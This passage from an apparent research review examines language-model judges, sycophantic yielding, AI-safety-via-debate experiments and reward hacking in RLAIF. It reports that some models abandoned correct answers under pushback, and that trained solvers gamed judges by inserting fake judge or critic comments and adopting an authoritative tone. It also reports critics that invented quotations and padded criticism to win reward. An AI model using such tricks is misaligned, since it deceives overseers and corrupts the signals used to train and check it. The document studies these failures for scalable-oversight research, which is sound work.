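| Average | 45% | 31% | 66% | 56% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini yielded more often in conversation than in the side-by-side format. Signal detection theory also applies here if yielding counts as accepting the objection. On the average figures, the models were somewhat less discerning in conversation (d′ was about 0.54, compared with 0.64 side by side), but mainly they became more likely to accept any objection (c was about 0.33 lower).

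Yielding still improved accuracy overall in this experiment. A model that never changed its answer would have stayed at about 50% accuracy, while the models reached about 61% in conversation and 62% side by side. Pushback from real users would help less, because a user who disagrees with a wrong answer is often wrong too.

#### Detailed but wrong reasoning

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much of the reasoning the user's message contained:

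| Contents of the objection | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer without reasons | 16% | 32% |
| About half of the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| All of the reasoning | 45% | 66% |

When an objection included all of its reasoning, models were nearly three times as likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but they also corrected more of their own mistakes. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right objections from wrong ones, stayed between about 0.45 and 0.54 in all three rows, so the extra detail mostly made them give in more often, whether or not the objection was right. Plausible explanations had much the same effect on the judges of image questions.

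The quality of the reasoning had some influence. Another model scored the original answer and the objection on a 25-point scale in 319 of the disagreements. When a model yielded, the objection scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the original answer, and when it held firm, the original answer scored an average of 2.6 points higher than the objection. But the scoring model may have overrated the same bad arguments that led models to yield.

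Models gave up 76% of their right answers after a short, confident correction without reasons, the most effective message tested, compared with 45% after the full argument. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual assertiveness can sometimes matter more than reasoning. But the messages with full reasoning included an explicit request for the model to assess the argument and consider its own earlier analysis, while the short correction did not. A model could have treated the correction as an instruction about which answer to give.

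#### Resisting bad objections and accepting good ones

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, but in Suttle and Lillis's legal experiments the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 also yielded more in conversation.

Reducing a model's deference to users may not reduce its deference to experts. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that the two kinds of deference are not interchangeable. To isolate deference to a source, it tests each question with no source, with a source that endorses the right answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong answer.

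Training a model never to back down would make it reject good objections as well as bad ones. In Kim and Khashabi's data, models corrected two thirds of wrong answers after reading a full argument, and a model trained this way would lose those corrections. A useful training set therefore needs both good and bad objections, and a test should report how often the model accepts each kind.

The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on its own verdicts also became more willing to accept users' framing of their problems, so training a model to be decisive is not enough either.

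### Evidence on polish

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that a more scholarly style did not make a text more convincing to the models of the time, which suggests that those models did not simply prefer polished writing. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model one passage for each answer and asked it to answer yes or no. A passage's win rate was how often the model's answer matched the passage's.

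The researchers then rewrote some of the passages. Adding scientific references, technical language or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Making a passage more obviously about the question raised the win rate substantially. How easy a passage was to read made no difference. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also found that texts influenced models more when they mentioned the subject of the question.

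This is evidence against a preference for scholarly style, but the models in Wan and colleagues' study were answering questions, not grading arguments. When the researchers asked models how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers agreed with. A model could therefore rate a scholarly text highly even if the text hardly affects its answers.

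The fine-tuned judge of philosophical objections also gave nearly the same ratings when researchers reworded the objections, as did the model before fine-tuning.

The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study often penalised embellishment. Padding the better of two answers with redundant phrases changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts, beyond those that changed by chance. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered the share of verdicts in its favour by 32 to 39 percentage points, and rewriting it in an emotional tone lowered that share by 55 to 77 points. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded both padding and citations.

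These reactions may be partly justified. Some of the invented citations were absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela in an answer about birds leaving the nest. In the tests of padding and tone, both original answers were correct and one was better mainly because it was clearer, so an emotional rewrite could remove its advantage. The judges may have assessed clarity correctly, but they could also mark down a sound argument because it is badly written.

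The newer judges also detected obviously bad reasoning. The researchers replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense that still led to the right result, which made the other answer better. The 2026 judges failed to switch to the other answer in 2 to 10 of every 100 cases beyond what chance would produce, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the nonsense could be blatant, as in one version that calculated a price using unicorn horns, so this doesn't show that the judges would detect a subtle error.

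### Where presentation matters most

Presentation seems to matter most when the judge is unsure. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight judges that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, changes in presentation flipped 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and invented citations on the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts.

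This could explain some of the differences between tasks. Labels shifted verdicts more on short stories, which have no right answer to check, than on factual explanations. False notes from experts tended to have less effect on software tasks that came with tests the judge could run. The order of two answers had little effect on the five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study, but a larger effect on most judges in the difficult legal cases. The legal study used different models, so the difficulty of the cases may not be the only reason.

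Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that models are susceptible to plausible misinformation on questions of knowledge. On questions of reasoning, models show some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but it is fragile under pressure. A judge can check a step of reasoning from the text alone, which it can't do for a claim about an unfamiliar fact.

A claim about which answer is right can mislead even capable judges, whether it comes from an expert, a user or an explanation. But scholarly style and padding do little to help an answer with recent judges, and often hurt it. The main danger is therefore an argument that gives specific, relevant but false reasons, like the objection to premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

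None of these experiments used philosophical objections, which may be especially risky in this respect because a judge can't check them by querying a database or running tests. One could adapt the image study by taking good objections and ones that experts agree are bad, and adding to each a plausible explanation of why it succeeds. The two acceptance rates would show whether the explanations had made the judge more lenient or less able to tell good objections from bad ones.

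## Whether debate leads judges to the right answer

A judge that has accepted a plausible but false argument might reject it if someone pointed out the error. Debate, a method of supervising AI, relies on a second model to point out such errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for training AI systems on tasks whose results people can't check without help.

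### The proposal

A debate has five steps:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

After training, a model can simply answer questions without debating them.

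The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

Debate works perfectly in some artificial cases. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,000,000, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. One debater, Alice, answers 78,498. She then has to give the count for each half of the range, which is 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check, so Bob can't win if Alice tells the truth throughout.

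In theory, a judge limited to quick checks can use this kind of debate to settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take impossibly long. But this assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and a real opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a long, tangled argument.

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits, and it saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar chose three each. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and neither debater could misreport a pixel.

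### What the judge has to do

In an ordinary debate, the judge has to recognise which objections decide the question and dismiss the rest. Otherwise it lets a false claim stand by missing a sound objection, or makes an honest debater lose by accepting an empty one.

Suppose Claude Opus 4 judged a debate about the Aunt Dahlia argument, and one debater objected that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Opus 4 rated this objection nearly perfect when it assessed it without a debate. The other debater could reply that Aunt Dahlia may believe Bertie has a duty even if he has none. The debate would correct Opus 4's mistake only if Opus 4 recognized that this reply defeats the objection.

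The judge also has to hear enough of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine one model recommending a holiday in Alaska and another recommending Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would choose Alaska without knowing about the express service.

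To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. They expect some human judges to find this unnatural and to keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has refuted a different one. The rule also works badly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can still hold after one is refuted. They therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point and lose only if they overstate it. The judge then has to decide whether a debater's stated confidence was too high, which requires a good sense of argument strength.

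Another worry is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Conversations with a single model give some idea of how well people resist false claims when no opponent rebuts them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when humans did, so in a debate the opponent would have to make up the difference.

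### Debates about a hidden text

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also notes that many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

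The best early results for debate come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
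|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the model judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. Consistent with the premise, persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

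These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong so often.

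### Human and model judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates that did not depend on a hidden text. For each of ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. A judge picked the statement that seemed right, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

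People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, 92 people read the debates, and 38 of them were right before and 53 afterwards. With so few people, 53 is not clearly better than the 46 or so who would be right by guessing. Chance could also explain the nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracies. The debates corrected more readers than they misled, but readers were still often wrong afterwards.

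Ten topics are also too few to show that the gain generalizes, and no expert checked the statements. In another experiment, the final question was about a different fact about the same topic. People got it right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

Judges were more accurate when they were confident and when their judgements were combined by vote. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements in small groups by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting the groups discuss the debates did not improve accuracy further.

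The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |

Of these five changes, only GPT-5.2's gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 198 was statistically significant. The verdicts were not independent, because the judges saw each debate in two orders. Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly missed significance, but its accuracy fell significantly in consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The small model Gemma 3 4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates.

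The title's contrast between people and models needs some qualification, because even after debate lowered its accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people whom debate had helped. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. The experiment shows that debate can mislead a well-informed model, but it doesn't show that people are better judges.

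Carro and colleagues tried to put models in the position of mistaken people by prompting them with false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons to, so a model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

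### Claims on which people already have views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller gain among people who already knew more. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

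| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was greatest for people with mainstream views, at 15.2 percentage points. For sceptics it was 4.7 points and not significant. But debate improved both groups by about seven points. The advantage differed because consultancy hurt people with mainstream views and helped sceptics.

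Consultancy did the most damage when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy after consultancies. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that even after debates.

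Language models judging the same kind of claims after debates were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Prompting the models to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy to 78.5%.

### When a critic helps

In most of these experiments, one debater had to defend an answer it might not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let both debaters choose their positions. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

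The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, and how often the judge worked through the problem for itself when it reached a correct verdict:

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
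| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In all five pairs, models found solutions easier to verify than to produce, but that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

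In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is valuable if their verdicts are used as rewards, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. The three successful judges also ended up within three points of their critic's score, so they may have improved mainly by adopting the verdict of a better-informed, honest critic. This kind of improvement is useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can resist a deceptive critic.

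The rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent criticism was enough, whereas Irving and colleagues' theory relies mainly on the successive replies to lead judges to the right answer.

### Why the results differ

Studies of debate disagree partly because they use different baselines. Debate looks good compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but less good compared with a judge who already knows the answer.

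The size of the gain also depends on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Khan and colleagues' judges had never seen the story, so almost any genuine quotation gave them new information. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment knew little about the topics, while most of the models tested could already pick the true statement more than 80% of the time. Elasky and colleagues' first condition is a more precise version of this point, but it doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides, because the critic's stance there doesn't show which side it would have chosen.

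New information helps only if the judge can tell whether it is true and relevant. Verified quotations make this easy, and a judge can test a criticism of a program by working through an example. New information may leave judges more confused if they are too weak to check it, which could explain why Gemma 3 4B did so badly.

Kenton and colleagues' results also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Carro and colleagues tentatively offer the same explanation for their own results: Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far below it. If so, GPT-5.2, which is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, should have gained even less from debate, but it gained the most of the larger models.

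Philosophical objections are a hard case on this account. A capable debater may well see a flaw that the judge has missed, but the judge can check the point only by reasoning, and none of these experiments measured whether judges can do that.

### Rhetoric in debates between models

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can still mislead people when an opponent replies to it. Models argued over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, using only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways meant to exploit known biases in human judgement. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

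Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A shift of that size would turn an even split among judges into about 59 to 41. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. One kind also added a supporting reason, so its effect may not be purely rhetorical.

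The researchers had screened the altered debates on six model judges, keeping a debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it. Unscreened changes might have had less effect on people. But training a model to win debates would also select arguments for their effect on a judge, so the screened texts may be the more relevant test.

The altered side was as likely to be right as wrong, so the 8.6-point shift measures how far presentation moved verdicts, not a loss of accuracy. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages to little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the same side always spoke first in a given story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may just have been easier.

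People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the rhetoric may have helped them discount it. However, they identified the altered side after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more willing to find fault with the side they had rejected.

### Whether sincere debaters are more persuasive

A debater that defends a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore first asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the questions were repeated and reworded. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

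All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the debaters shared the judge's views, as similarly trained models might. They would then win more often when arguing sincerely, even if their arguments were no better. The judge does seem to have had firm views of its own, since in simultaneous debates it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it.

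A second result fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own belief. Without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant. The sincere arguments were therefore more persuasive but not stronger by this measure. Carro and colleagues instead suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

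Even if sincerity does help, it favours the truth only when the debaters' beliefs are true. These questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure whether debate led the judge to the right one. When the models read a description of a judge with opposing views, they often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own beliefs.

### Resolving disagreements instead of debating them

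Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models try to settle their disagreement before the judge decided:

1. Two models answer a difficult question independently. The researchers keep only questions on which exactly one of them is right.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
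3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads it and answers the question.

These are the average accuracies over graduate-level science questions and two other sets of expert questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
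| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

The judges chose between two answers, one of them correct, and after a debate they did no better than chance. They did better when the models explained their answers without replying to each other, so the arguing seems to have harmed the accuracy of judges this weak.

Disagreement resolution improved on debate most for weak judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two arguments, which an agreement hides from them.

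The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rarely had to choose between answers in this method, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they agreed, it adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Overall accuracy was 62.1%, so at least about a third of the discussions must have ended with both consultants agreeing on the wrong answer, and the judge almost never rejected it. Trusting the stronger consultant from the start would have been slightly more accurate, although a judge may not know which one is stronger.

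Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and argue that dishonest ones would defeat debate just as easily. Khan and colleagues' results count against that argument. One of their debaters always argued for a wrong answer, and human judges who could rely on verified quotations still chose the right one 88% of the time.

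## What happens when models are trained to win over a judge

In most of the experiments described so far, each verdict counted only once, so a judge that wrongly accepted one solution in twenty did limited harm. Such mistakes matter more when a developer trains a model on the verdicts. The model makes many attempts at each task and learns to repeat whatever the judge accepted, so a mistake that the judge rarely made at first can become common.

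In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge assigns the reward. Developers can use RLAIF for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research. The main danger is reward hacking, in which the model gets more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

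A simplified example shows how reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. One solution in a thousand is wrong but claims that an expert has checked it, and the judge accepts 95% of these. Each round of training makes each kind of solution more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

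| Rounds of training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 99% |
| 30 | 84% | 74% |
| 50 | 94% | 8% |

For ten rounds, training seems to work very well. Then the model comes to rely mostly on the false claim about the expert, because no other claim has a higher acceptance rate. A developer who saw only the reward would see steady progress throughout.

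The judge's other mistakes did no lasting harm in this example, because wrong solutions without the trick soon disappeared. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly expects random errors to average out over training. Its remaining concern is systematic errors, such as favoring claims that exploit the judge's biases.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. Their experiment at Google DeepMind worked as follows:

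1. The solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and writes a short criticism of it.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

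Training updated a single model that played both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon surpassed the judge, as a future model might surpass the older model supervising it.

The researchers compared this with ordinary RLAIF, which had no critic, and with training in which a program checked the final answers. Except in that last condition, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

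Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes reduces random error, but it doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time.

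The solver could apply these tricks to any problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, the model trained on checked answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, probably because the same weakness in a judge can appear on every problem. A model could therefore learn a trick from just a few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

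### Measuring whether the judge is still reliable

Raw accuracy can hide a judge's decline. Suppose a judge assesses 100 solutions early in training and another 100 later, and 70 are right each time:

| | Early: accepted | Early: rejected | Later: accepted | Later: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 60 | 10 | 69 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions | 10 | 20 | 27 | 3 |

The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 72%, but it now accepts nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four kinds of verdict into account:

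MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. In the example, the early MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / 2,100, or about 0.52, and the later one is (69 × 3 − 27 × 1) / 898, or about 0.20.

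In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

### A small gain in accuracy and a longer-lasting judge

The solver's best accuracy on new problems depended on the source of its reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

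Replacing the judge with an answer checker raised peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Adding a critic to the judge raised it by 2.1 points, about 45% as much.

That percentage is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences, and the answer checker had only one training run, compared with three for the judge alone and four for debate. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

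More importantly, debate kept the judge reliable for longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. To get 72.6% with ordinary RLAIF, a developer would have to stop training at exactly the right moment, and finding that moment requires the correct answers. A developer without them would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model.

The judge may have lasted longer partly because training was slower. The researchers reduced the learning rate by a factor of four in the debates to keep them stable, and only half of each batch of data trained the solver to write solutions. Slower training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the solver in the debates reached a higher accuracy than the other solver ever did, and it didn't show the same tricks even late in training.

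Two other changes to ordinary RLAIF worsened the results. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Longer debates for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the criticism. When it could reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic but no reply.

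In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, adding a reply did not help, because the critic alone already kept the judge reliable. An extra turn may therefore help mainly when the judge is weak.

Accuracy improved even though these debates were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

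Instructions to be honest or dishonest had little lasting effect on the solver. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later learned to ignore the instruction because right answers earned more reward. The reward also worked against honesty in the critic. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because doing so lowered its reward.

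### Critics that write at length

When critics could write as much as they liked, their criticisms grew much longer and they won almost every case, because the judge favoured long criticism. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these early experiments. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both get no reward, so training doesn't favour the right ones.

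Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay under 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's original solution had no such limit. Results were similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them.

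This seems to conflict with Lukassen and colleagues' finding that recent judges often penalise padding. However, those judges were newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the padding was redundant phrases that nobody had optimised. A critic in training can keep trying until it finds a kind of added length that the judge rewards. Stronger judges are also still vulnerable, though less so. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for a very small Qwen model to about 0.13 for stronger MiniMax models.

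Some sound objections need more than the 150 words the cap allows. A critic might spot a subtle error but lack the space to explain why it matters, and the judge would then reward a wrong solution. The objection to premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument would fit easily, but one that depends on a long proof or several distinctions might not.

Even with the cap, the critic learned both to point out steps that the solver had skipped and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of the critic's success to going second, which let it tailor its criticism to the solution, whereas the solver had to prepare for any criticism.

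The researchers are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The comparison holds only while the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. They concede that the critic's capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws look like attempts to hack the judge.

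A further experiment suggests the judge also limited what an honest critic could achieve. The researchers trained critics on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for correctly judging whether a solution was right learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

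### Why similar experiments had different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models at about the same time. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Accuracy can improve under such a judge because the solver responds to differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions are still rewarded four times as often. But the gap is small, and a critic that got slightly better at winning could remove it.

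Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could solve and assess most of their problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. A critic gains more from inventing errors when it has few real ones to find and little space to look for them. The length of the criticism may also matter, since 768 tokens is several times as long as a 150-word criticism. Speaking order can't explain the difference in results, because the critic spoke last in the main debates of both experiments.

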